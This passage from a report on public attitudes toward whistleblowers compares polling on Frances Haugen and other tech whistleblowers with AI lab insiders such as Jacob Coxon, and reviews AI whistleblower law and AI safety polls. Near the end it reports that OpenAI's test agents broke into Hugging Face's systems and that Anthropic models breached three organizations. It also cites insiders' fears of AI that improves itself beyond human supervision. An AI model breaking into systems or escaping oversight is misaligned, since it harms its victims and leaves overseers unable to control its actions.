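The Eurobarometer percentages should be compared cautiously because respondents could choose only three reasons. In the six countries where the fewest people mentioned betrayal, an average of 38% said reporting was pointless, compared with 28% in the six where the most people mentioned it. Bulgarians may dislike informers as much as Danes do but choose three other reasons they consider more important. The question was also about why "people" stay silent, so respondents could choose betrayal because they think others see reporting that way, even if they disagree.

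Translation also makes it harder to compare countries. The French *lanceur d'alerte*, someone who raises an alarm, sounds public-spirited, while *délateur* suggests a malicious informer. German speakers often borrow the English word "whistleblower", which lacks the ugly history of *Denunziant*. If replacing "leaker" with "whistle-blower" changes opinions within English, such differences in wording could easily make countries that agree about the conduct appear to disagree. Park and colleagues and the Greenwich survey both reduced this problem by describing what the person did instead of using a label.

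People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. If British students tend to give higher scores than South Korean students, their higher ratings of internal reports might not reflect greater approval. The gap between two ratings by the same students is more reliable, because a habit of scoring high or low affects both.

The hardest part of comparing countries is separating approval of reporting from trust in whoever receives the report. Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025) describe a Eurobarometer survey in which 97% of Greeks considered corruption widespread, while the share was lowest in Finland and Denmark. Greeks who see a bribe may stay silent because they expect the report to reach someone who also takes bribes.

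Only 12% of Maltese respondents to the 2026 Eurobarometer trusted the justice system to deal with corruption reports, according to MaltaToday's *67% of Maltese see corruption in building permits sector, highest in EU*. In the same survey, 42% named retaliation and weak protection as a reason to stay silent, more than in any other EU country except Cyprus. People who fear retaliation may stay silent and still admire those who speak up, so a low reporting rate is weak evidence of a culture hostile to whistleblowers.

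## How the public received technology industry whistleblowers

An employee who exposes a technology company betrays an employer rather than a country, so the word "traitor" fits her less well than Snowden's critics thought it fit him. Many people also use the company's products, so they have a personal reason to care about what she discloses. Four such whistleblowers became well known between 2018 and 2022, before the companies that build the most capable AI models were prominent. Pollsters studied the public's response in detail for only one of them, Frances Haugen.

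### Four disclosures

| Whistleblower | Role | What they disclosed | Route | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Wylie (2018) | Former data consultant at Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | Documents on the firm's use of data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles | The *Observer* and the *New York Times*, then a British parliamentary committee | He was a contractor who left in 2014 and knew nothing first-hand about its later work |
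| Sophie Zhang (2020–21) | Data scientist at Facebook | A long memo, and later documents, on politicians' use of fake accounts and pages | Internal reports, then the *Guardian* | It disagreed with her account of its priorities |
| Frances Haugen (2021) | Product manager at Facebook | Thousands of pages of internal research and other documents | The SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal* | Her testimony did not reflect the company its staff knew |
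| Peiter Zatko (2022) | Head of security at Twitter | A complaint alleging serious security failures, with supporting documents | US regulators and Congress, with press coverage | It had fired him for poor performance, and his account was inaccurate |

Wylie acknowledged that he had helped build the system he exposed, so he did not meet one of Richardson and McGlynn's conditions for a heroic whistleblower. He also never worked for Facebook, so by Near and Miceli's definition he blew the whistle on Cambridge Analytica, even though Facebook attracted much of the anger.

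Zhang came closest to being an employee who goes to the press after internal reports fail, a case the experiments on Dr Bauer did not test. She had spent much of her time at Facebook pressing colleagues to act on the fake accounts. When Facebook fired her, she turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 that would have restricted what she could say. Her best-known examples came from Honduras and Azerbaijan, which few American or British readers follow closely.

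Zatko had the highest rank of the four and the most relevant expertise, but his timing made his motive easy to question. His complaint became public while Elon Musk was trying to get out of buying Twitter for $44 billion, and it gave Musk new arguments. Twitter called the timing opportunistic and suggested that Zatko wanted to harm the company. His lawyers replied that he had begun preparing his disclosures before Musk became involved.

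There seems to be no published poll on what people thought of Wylie, Zhang or Zatko. After Wylie's disclosures, pollsters mostly asked about privacy and trust in Facebook.

### How many people heard Haugen

Haugen had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with misuse of the platform around elections. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on her documents in September 2021 without naming her. She revealed her identity on television on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

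Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021) asked 2,200 US adults between October 8 and 12 how much they had seen, read or heard about four recent events:

| Event | A lot | Some | Not much | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | 34% | 31% | 15% | 20% |
| Whistleblower's testimony to Congress | 21% | 36% | 18% | 25% |
| *Wall Street Journal* report on Instagram and teenagers | 12% | 31% | 21% | 36% |
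| Facebook executive's testimony defending Instagram | 11% | 28% | 24% | 36% |

More people had heard about Haugen's testimony than about the newspaper report based on her documents. A named person answering senators' questions on television may be more memorable than a leaked slide about body image, though the testimony was also more recent. Even fewer people had heard Facebook's defense, so some of the public probably heard the accusation but not the company's reply.

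Awareness of the testimony varied more by age than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 72% had heard at least some news of it, compared with 48% of those under 35, although much of the testimony concerned young people. The figure was 65% for Democrats and 57% for Republicans.

### How many people believed her

Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans and 1,545 Canadians, taken between October 8 and 10, in which 59% of Americans and 64% of Canadians thought Haugen's claims were true. According to the data company Statista, 17% of Americans and 10% of Canadians did not believe them. That leaves about a quarter in each country who took neither view.

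Canadians and Americans differed by only five points on Haugen, compared with 16 points on whether Snowden was a hero. This may be partly because Haugen exposed a company rather than American state secrets. However, the two questions are only loosely comparable. Canadians were also more critical of Facebook in general. For example, 78% of Canadians said it amplified hate speech, compared with 65% of Americans.

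Many people thought Facebook was harmful without endorsing Haugen's claims. Leger found that 82% of Americans thought Facebook could harm children and teenagers who used it, so at least 23% held that view but did not say that her claims were true. They may have been unsure what she had claimed. She also accused Facebook of more than causing harm. Fortune (2021) quotes her as saying that the company "intentionally hides vital information from the public", and people could believe that Instagram was bad for children without knowing what its executives knew.

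None of these polls measured approval of Haugen, so they suggest that most Americans believed her, but not that most considered her a hero.

### Where the parties agreed

Leger's summary does not break down belief in Haugen's claims by party. The party figures that do exist concern Facebook and what to do about it. These are from the Morning Consult poll taken the week after her testimony:

| View | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
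|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook does not do enough to protect its users | 60% | 62% | 58% | 58% |
| Congress should make Facebook disclose its internal research | 68% | 72% | 64% | 69% |
| Congress should create a body of former tech workers to investigate Facebook's algorithms | 62% | 71% | 52% | 59% |
| Support government regulation of social media companies | 52% | 64% | 42% | 48% |

Democrats and Republicans were within four points of each other on whether Facebook protects its users and whether it should publish its research. The gap grew to 16 points on "government regulation", even though making a company publish its research is a form of regulation. Republicans may have been reacting to the phrase, or they may have liked that measure and distrusted others. Haugen's cause will look more partisan in a poll about regulation alone than in one about disclosure.

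A CNN poll of 1,004 adults in early November found a smaller gap between the parties. According to KVIA, a Texas television station, 55% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans wanted the federal government to regulate Facebook more. Unlike Morning Consult, CNN let people answer that regulation should stay the same, and 35% of all adults did, according to The Hill's *3 in 4 say Facebook is making society worse*. Some Democrats who support regulation in principle may have chosen that answer.

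In the same poll, more Republicans (71%) than Democrats (58%) did not trust large technology companies to act in users' best interests, according to The Independent's *Three out of four Americans say Facebook is making society worse*. Distrust of a company does not always lead to support for government action against it. In a Quinnipiac University poll taken just after the testimony, there was also "no consensus" on whether the government should police these companies, the university's analyst Tim Malloy says in The Hill's *70 percent of Americans say Facebook, Twitter do more harm than good*.

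Democrats and Republicans may also have had different complaints about Facebook. According to a comment in AP-NORC's *Americans agree misinformation is a problem, poll shows*, attacking Facebook is popular by a large margin, but "each side has its own reasons". A Democrat who says Facebook fails to protect its users may be thinking of false claims about vaccines, while a Republican may be thinking of posts it wrongly removed. Both could welcome Haugen's documents but disagree about what to do in response.

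### What set Haugen apart

Haugen relied on the work of Facebook's own researchers, so the company could not easily dismiss her documents as a former employee's opinions. It argued instead that the *Journal* had misread the research, since the teenage girls surveyed said Instagram helped with most of the problems they were asked about. That was a fair point about the evidence, but the public still heard Facebook arguing about the harm to some girls.

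She had also given the documents to the SEC under whistleblower protections and spoke publicly to Congress, so the press penalty seen in the German experiments might have been smaller for her. Supporters could describe her as someone who had gone to the authorities, while the newspaper publicized her disclosures.

Frances Haugen received more attention than Peiter Zatko, though both had supporting documents and went to regulators, Congress and the press. The same nonprofit, Whistleblower Aid, represented them both. Her documents and choice of channels therefore can't fully explain the attention she received. The clearest differences are that Zatko had no comparable publicity campaign, his case became entangled in a takeover fight, and his subject was computer security.

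Haugen's subject was easier to care about. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), her written testimony, lists harm to children before division and damage to democracy. The BBC reported that senators from both parties expressed concern about the effect of Facebook and Instagram on teenagers' mental health. The public had similar priorities. Morning Consult reports that 77% of respondents to the October poll wanted Congress to strengthen protections for children on social media, a larger share than supported the disclosure of internal research.

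The harm to children may also have made it harder to blame users. In CNN's poll, 76% said that Facebook made society worse. Among those who saw a problem, 55% blamed the way people use Facebook and 45% blamed the way it is run, according to The Washington Times (2021), so only about a third of all adults mainly blamed how it is run, as Haugen did. But few people would tell a 13-year-old with an eating disorder that they should have known better, as they might tell an adult who believes a conspiracy theory.

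The four cases differ in so many ways, and there is a poll about only one of the whistleblowers, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these advantages contributed. A less sympathetic subject with Haugen's publicity might have done just as well.

### Attacks on her motives and backing

Haugen's critics pointed out that she had donated to Democrats. They also objected to her professional help. Bill Burton, a former spokesman for President Obama, owned the public relations firm that represented her, and an organization funded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar helped with her publicity in Europe. These critics saw her more as the face of a campaign than as a troubled employee. Some conservatives thought the campaign's real aim was to make Facebook remove more political speech.

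Facebook questioned Frances Haugen's knowledge more than her politics. It said that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had not worked on child safety. She acknowledged the last point in her testimony.

The best reply to most of these criticisms is that the documents' contents did not depend on her. Her donations could explain why she disclosed the research on teenagers, but they could not have affected what the researchers found. They might have affected which documents she chose to copy, though, and outsiders could not see the rest. A lone employee accusing one of the world's largest companies also has an obvious use for publicists, since the company has plenty of its own. Their help shows that other people wanted her to succeed, but not that they prompted her to disclose the documents.

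Frances Haugen said she acted out of loyalty as well as concern for others. She told senators that she had joined Facebook because she thought it had "the potential to bring out the best in us". This resembles the "larger loyalty" defense, except that she appealed to the company's stated purpose as well as the public interest. It also presents her as someone who wanted to repair Facebook, which makes malice less plausible.

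Grow Progress' *Regulating Facebook* describes a test of whether the political attack on Haugen worked. Grow Progress, which tests political messages for campaigns, ran the project with Strategic Victory Fund, a progressive group. The hostile message quoted the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, which called her a "partisan activist" with a record of donations to "far-left Democrats".

The attack reduced support for regulating Facebook only among Republicans. Messages in favor of regulation erased the drop, especially those that used a messenger or values chosen to appeal to Republicans. But the drop may last a long time among people who never see such a message, so Grow Progress goes too far in concluding that the damage was not durable.

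The test also measured support for regulation rather than opinions of Haugen. Republicans who read the attack may have decided she was dishonest, or they may have believed her but concluded that regulating Facebook was a Democratic project. Only the first would mean the attack had damaged her reputation. A firm that sells persuasive messages also has a commercial interest in finding that they work.

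### What changed afterward

Measuring how far Haugen changed opinion would require asking the same questions before and after her disclosures, ideally with no other major events in between. But the outage, which more people had heard about, came the day before her testimony. By the time of CNN's poll, other news organizations had published stories from her documents and Facebook had changed its company name to Meta.

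Morning Consult asked about regulation twice in its October survey, apparently once before and once after the questions about the testimony and other news. Support rose from 52% to 54% overall, from 64% to 68% among Democrats and from 48% to 50% among Republicans, and did not change among independents. No comparison group answered twice without the news questions, so the rise may have another cause. Most respondents already knew about the testimony, so the repeated question mainly tested the effect of reminding people about it.

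Of the people who supported regulation, 29% had heard a lot about Haugen's testimony, compared with 17% of those who opposed regulation. Haugen may have persuaded some of the supporters, but this difference is weak evidence that she did. People who already worried about Facebook had more reason to follow the news, and older people were both better informed and more supportive of regulation.

Some of the concern clearly came before Haugen went public. Hendrix (2022), in *Survey*, suggests that American adults did not need to see evidence like the leaked documents to form a view about regulating technology companies. In *National Tracking Poll #2110001* (2021), which began two days before Haugen revealed her identity, Morning Consult asked whether social media companies should offer platforms for children aged 10 to 12. Facebook had planned one, Instagram Kids, and paused it in late September.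 The *Journal*'s articles about Haugen's documents may have contributed to that decision, but so may the objections that state attorneys general had raised in May. Her personal credibility cannot have mattered, because the public did not yet know who she was.

The legal changes are just as hard to attribute to the whistleblowers. Haugen and Zhang both gave evidence to the British committee examining a draft online safety law, but the government had published the draft five months before they appeared. Parliament passed the law in 2023. The European Union had also proposed its Digital Services Act before they testified, in 2020. In the United States, the senators who led Haugen's hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months later. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. Haugen more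 plausibly influenced this bill than the European laws, although both senators had been investigating the subject before she testified.

Wylie's disclosures had a more traceable effect. Within days, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating Facebook's privacy practices, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. The European privacy law that took effect two months after the disclosures did not result from them, because the European Union had adopted it in 2016. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter about two months after Zatko's complaint became public, and he changed the company so much that later opinions of it reveal little about Zatko.

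The link between Haugen's disclosures and public opinion weakens with time. The Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-YOUGOV POLL, MICROSITE UPDATE* claims near-universal support for holding Google and Meta accountable. The group campaigns against these companies and chose to release the survey just before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify in trials over social media addiction. By then the public had also seen years of further reporting and new internal documents from the trials. Haugen may have made some of this possible, but respondents could have reached the same opinion without remembering her name.

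## AI lab insiders: what they have disclosed and what the public has been asked

AI lab insiders are current or former employees of the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024 they have complained to a regulator, published open letters and issued public warnings when they resigned. Most have warned of future dangers, and few have released internal documents as Frances Haugen did at Facebook.

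The table summarizes the best-known cases. Equity means company shares that employees receive as part of their pay. Employees have already earned their vested equity but must stay longer to earn unvested equity.

| Act | Route | Evidence offered | Money at stake | What the claim concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements (May 2024) | Press | The terms of the agreements | Departing employees' vested equity | Past conduct |
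| Complaint about OpenAI's agreements (2024) | SEC, then Congress | The agreements | A possible SEC award | Past conduct |
| "Right to warn" letter (June 2024) | Open letter | The signers' general account of what companies keep secret | For former OpenAI staff, the equity that the company had just promised not to take | Present secrecy and future risk |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | Open letter | The signers' own judgment | Their jobs and equity, though Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter | Mainly future risk |
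| Jacob Coxon's resignation (September 2026) | Social media, then interviews | His account of colleagues' views, and incidents already public | Unvested Anthropic equity | Mainly future risk |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticize the company or disclose information about it, and that those who refused would lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the agreements would have barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI, even over facts that were already public. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that employees who criticized the company would lose all the equity they had earned.

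OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. Outsiders could judge this dispute more easily than most disputes about AI because the terms were in writing, the company had apologized for them, and understanding them took no technical knowledge. The agreements also make former employees' silence before May 2024 hard to interpret, because someone who said nothing may have had no concerns or may have been protecting their shares.

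Some insiders also complained to the SEC's chairman in a letter about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI that he had obtained the letter. He worried that the agreements were stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that he had witnessed a violation of the company's internal safety protocols, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). He also told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence, and he believes that such AI could contribute to human extinction. Someone could believe either claim and reject the other, because the alleged violation is a past event that an investigator could check against the company's records, while the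 warning about extinction is a prediction.

### Two open letters

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and more than a dozen other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of advanced AI. AI workers had spoken out before, including at Google in 2021 after the leaders of its Ethical AI team lost their jobs, but the 2024 letter was about the rules for speaking out rather than one company's treatment of its staff.

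The signers wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). They added that companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

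AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogs claims about AI, lists the four commitments the signers wanted from companies:

- no agreements that prevent employees from criticizing the company over risks
- a way to report concerns internally that is verifiably anonymous
- a culture that allows employees to raise concerns with regulators and the public
- no retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

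The letter's last commitment allows employees to make secrets public only when other routes have failed. Many respondents in the University of Greenwich survey took a similar view of going to the media. The letter itself described no specific danger, and its signers were mostly asking for permission to disclose things later.

In July 2026, a much larger group published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. More than 1,100 employees had signed it at launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The difference in numbers doesn't show how much concern had grown, because signing a letter that an employer supports is less risky than signing one that criticizes the employer's secrecy.

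The endorsements also make it doubtful that signing the letter was whistleblowing. Near and Miceli count internal reports as whistleblowing because they challenge the organization's authority, but a statement that management supports challenges it much less. People who think well of the signers may be approving of experts who agree with their employers rather than of someone who defies them.

### Resignations with a public warning

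Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* describes three insiders who resigned from AI labs and gave public warnings. In 2024 William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma announced he was leaving Anthropic and warned that "the world is in peril". He mentioned AI among other dangers, and felt unable to act with enough integrity at the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and his warning reached far more people than the other two.

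Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

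People viewed the post over 170 million times in about a week, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. The view count reflects attention but doesn't show how many people agreed with the post, because it includes people who opened it to mock it and can count the same person many times.

#### What Coxon could know

Coxon's most alarming claim was about the future, so Anthropic's files cannot confirm it. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they were not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level.

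He claimed that neither company was currently acting responsibly, without referring to a broken rule or a cover-up. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He expected pressure to win would eventually lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process". These statements are consistent if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible in itself. But a reader who saw only the post might assume he had witnessed specific misconduct.

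Coxon had a stronger basis for describing what his colleagues believed, since an insider is well placed to know this and other insiders can confirm or deny it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger publicly said Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

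Hubinger's reply strongly supports the claim that some senior staff hold these fears, because he still worked at Anthropic and had no obvious reason to embarrass it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, as saying many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the possible bad outcomes at the current pace.

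None of this shows how common such views are. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes the belief that AI will cause human extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. That is consistent with Hubinger's view, since someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction thinks it will probably not happen. Coxon wrote only that people in the industry thought AI "could" kill everyone, and news reports that omit "could" make his colleagues sound much more pessimistic.

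Some coverage also exaggerated his time at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but that period included his time at OpenAI, and he spent only four months of it at Anthropic.

#### What he gave up

Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any stock vests, and Coxon left two months short of that. He said he had nothing to gain from boosting the company's valuation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with researchers who stayed for years at other companies and cashed out before raising the alarm.

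He still holds OpenAI stock and could profit if Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI. This is an unconvincing motive, though, because he attacked both companies and called for measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models, that would probably reduce the value of his shares.

#### Whether a prediction is whistleblowing

NDTV calls Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, while Mint and Stanciuc call him a researcher. Prasad objects to the label in *There will always be an AI whistleblower*, arguing that whistleblowers report an organization committing a crime, whereas AI insiders predict that something terrible may happen. He argues that "warning" or "prophecy" would be a better word.

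Prasad's definition requires a crime, which makes it stricter than Near and Miceli's definition or the US law on federal employees. It would exclude an engineer who warned that a bridge was about to collapse, unless somebody had committed a crime. But Prasad's objection points to a real difference, since Coxon revealed no hidden incident and released no documents. His most informative disclosure was what his colleagues said in private.

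Prasad also thinks such warnings are inevitable because in any large group of AI workers, a few will expect disaster, those few are more likely to quit, and journalists will interview them instead of the contented majority. This is a good reason not to treat one resignation as representative, but it is less persuasive about Hubinger, who did not quit, and about the more than 1,100 people who signed the July letter. Hubinger and the signatories still chose to speak, so only a survey of all staff could answer Prasad's question about what the average employee believes.

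He also wonders why Coxon talks about finding another job if everyone is about to die. But Coxon did not claim that extinction was certain, and someone who sees a serious risk of it still needs an income.

### Completed incidents that insiders can cite

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither company knew at first, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

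Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Unlike predictions, these incidents have real victims and records of what happened, which insiders can cite. Coxon said OpenAI's agents had acted "entirely of their own accord" and called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots". A listener who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can still see that AI agents have already broken into a company.

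Insiders did not expose these break-ins, however. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies and outside investigators. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September, so he had probably left OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. He was interpreting public information about that attack, much as an outside expert would.

Because the companies had already made the incidents public, an insider could discuss them without revealing secrets, and the companies could not deny that they happened. But the disclosures also make it harder to accuse the companies of a cover-up. An insider could still reveal, for example, that managers had ignored a warning before the tests or had delayed telling the victims. That would expose past wrongdoing by people, whereas the break-ins were accidents from the companies' point of view.

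The incidents prove that a company can lose control of its agents during a test. They also make it more plausible that more capable agents could do greater damage, but they do not show how likely a future system is to improve itself beyond human control.

### Where insiders can report with legal protection

Bullock and Arnold give an example of the problem facing lawmakers. An AI company learns from a safety test that its new model can, with some effort from the user, plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model. It is unclear whether this is illegal. An employee who told a government agency could therefore lose her job with no legal remedy, because California's general whistleblower law, the most important one for employees of these companies, protects only reports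 of lawbreaking.

#### California

California addressed part of this gap in 2025 with Senate Bill 53. The law protects employees of the largest AI developers who report certain risks or noncompliance with the law, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *SB 53* also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. The exemption should make people more willing to report, but it also means the public may never hear about a report or be able to judge the person who made it.

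Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticizes the law as too narrow. The law applies only to companies that use the most computing power, so it does not cover most people who work at AI companies. The reported risk must also be "catastrophic", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might have to argue that the same agents could do far more harm next time.

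#### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would apply nationwide. Senator Grassley introduced it with senators from both parties in 2025, and a Democrat and a Republican introduced the House version. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, describes it as active but stalled in committee.

The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that could let outsiders steal an AI model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. Companies could not use contracts to make employees give up these rights, which addresses the problem OpenAI's exit agreements revealed.

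According to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP, whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, only that they acted in good faith. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the standard as reasonable belief, a more demanding test that already applies to federal employees.

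Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several gaps:

- **The company's response:** a whistleblower would have to show that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger, as well as that the danger existed. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any action it had taken.
- **Outside testers:** researchers at independent organizations often test models before release without working for the developer, so the bill may not protect them.
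- **State laws:** the bill covers violations of federal law only, although states have regulated AI faster than Congress has.
- **Equity:** an employee who wins her case would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, but courts have not settled whether such remedies include unvested shares.
- **Visas:** the bill does not mention retaliation that affects an employee's immigration status.

The gap on equity matters at a company like Anthropic because an employee fired for raising a safety concern four months after joining could lose shares worth much more than her salary. Coxon gave up his shares by choice, so no whistleblower law would have returned them.

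Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would probably not cover highly speculative fears about the future or disclosures to the media. They defend these limits as a way to protect trade secrets from disgruntled employees. Coxon's post on X was speculative and public, so it would almost certainly fall outside the bill. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. That exception would help someone whose managers had ignored her, but probably not an employee who went straight to social media.

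#### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has explicitly protected whistleblowers since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive already protects some public disclosures, such as those about an imminent danger to the public, so it is more generous than the American bill in this respect. It protects reports of breaches, not of lawful dangers. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could itself be a breach.

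### Polls about whistleblower protection

Nobody appears to have polled the public on Coxon, Kokotajlo or any other named AI insider. There also seems to be no published experiment in which participants judge a fictional one. It is therefore unknown what share of the public sees these people as heroes, believes them, or thinks they betrayed their employers, and how much these views differ by party.

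One poll did ask about legal protection for AI whistleblowers. In August 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute surveyed 1,000 California voters about Senate Bill 1047, an earlier and stricter AI bill. According to the institute's *Poll*, voters rejected several proposed changes, including narrower whistleblower protections. The institute supported the strict version and accused Anthropic of trying to "water down" the bill, so its description of the results is not neutral.

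Americans strongly support protection for other kinds of whistleblowers. In a Marist poll commissioned by Whistleblower Network News and described by the National Whistleblower Center, 81% of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger protection for employees who report corporate fraud, and 86% supported stronger protection for federal whistleblowers. Respondents may feel differently about an AI researcher who predicts harm than about an employee who has evidence of fraud.

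### Polls about AI safety and AI companies

Pollsters have asked much more about AI itself than about AI lab insiders. The polls about AI show whether the public shares insiders' concerns, but not whether it approves of the insiders.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

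Common Dreams describes a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters on a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) also reports results by party, from a survey that Public First conducted for Politico in mid-September, with people classified by how they voted in 2024. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports results by party from an AP-NORC poll.

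| Poll | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep AI safety and data security rules even if development is slower | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Support the bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 72% | 63% |
| AP-NORC, in Boston 25 News | AI is developing too fast | 64% | About three-quarters | About half |
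| Public First, in The Blaze | Pause AI development to reduce risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |

Democrats were more cautious than Republicans in every poll, but the two parties did not take opposite sides the way they did over the Ukraine whistleblower. Most Republicans supported a bill from two progressive lawmakers.

Support depends on the question's wording, as it did for Snowden. Among people who gave an opinion, 73% supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll and 61% wanted a pause in Public First's. Fewer people wanted to stop when they could choose something milder. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Similarly, the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans wanted to slow AI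 development but not stop it. Coxon's proposal for a temporary ban on improving models therefore goes further than many people who share his concern want.

#### Trust in the companies

The public also distrusts the companies that insiders criticize. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a YouGov survey of nearly 52,000 people that Anthropic commissioned in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

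Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) comes closest to measuring the motives people attribute to the industry. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for themselves. Of these adults, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% thought both motives were equally strong, and 33% were unsure.

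This question was about companies, not employees, and the poll predates both the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation. People may be just as suspicious of a letter that companies endorse. They may be less suspicious of someone who quits, or they may suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise the technology's power. Coxon evidently expected that suspicion, because he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

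#### Whether the warnings changed opinion

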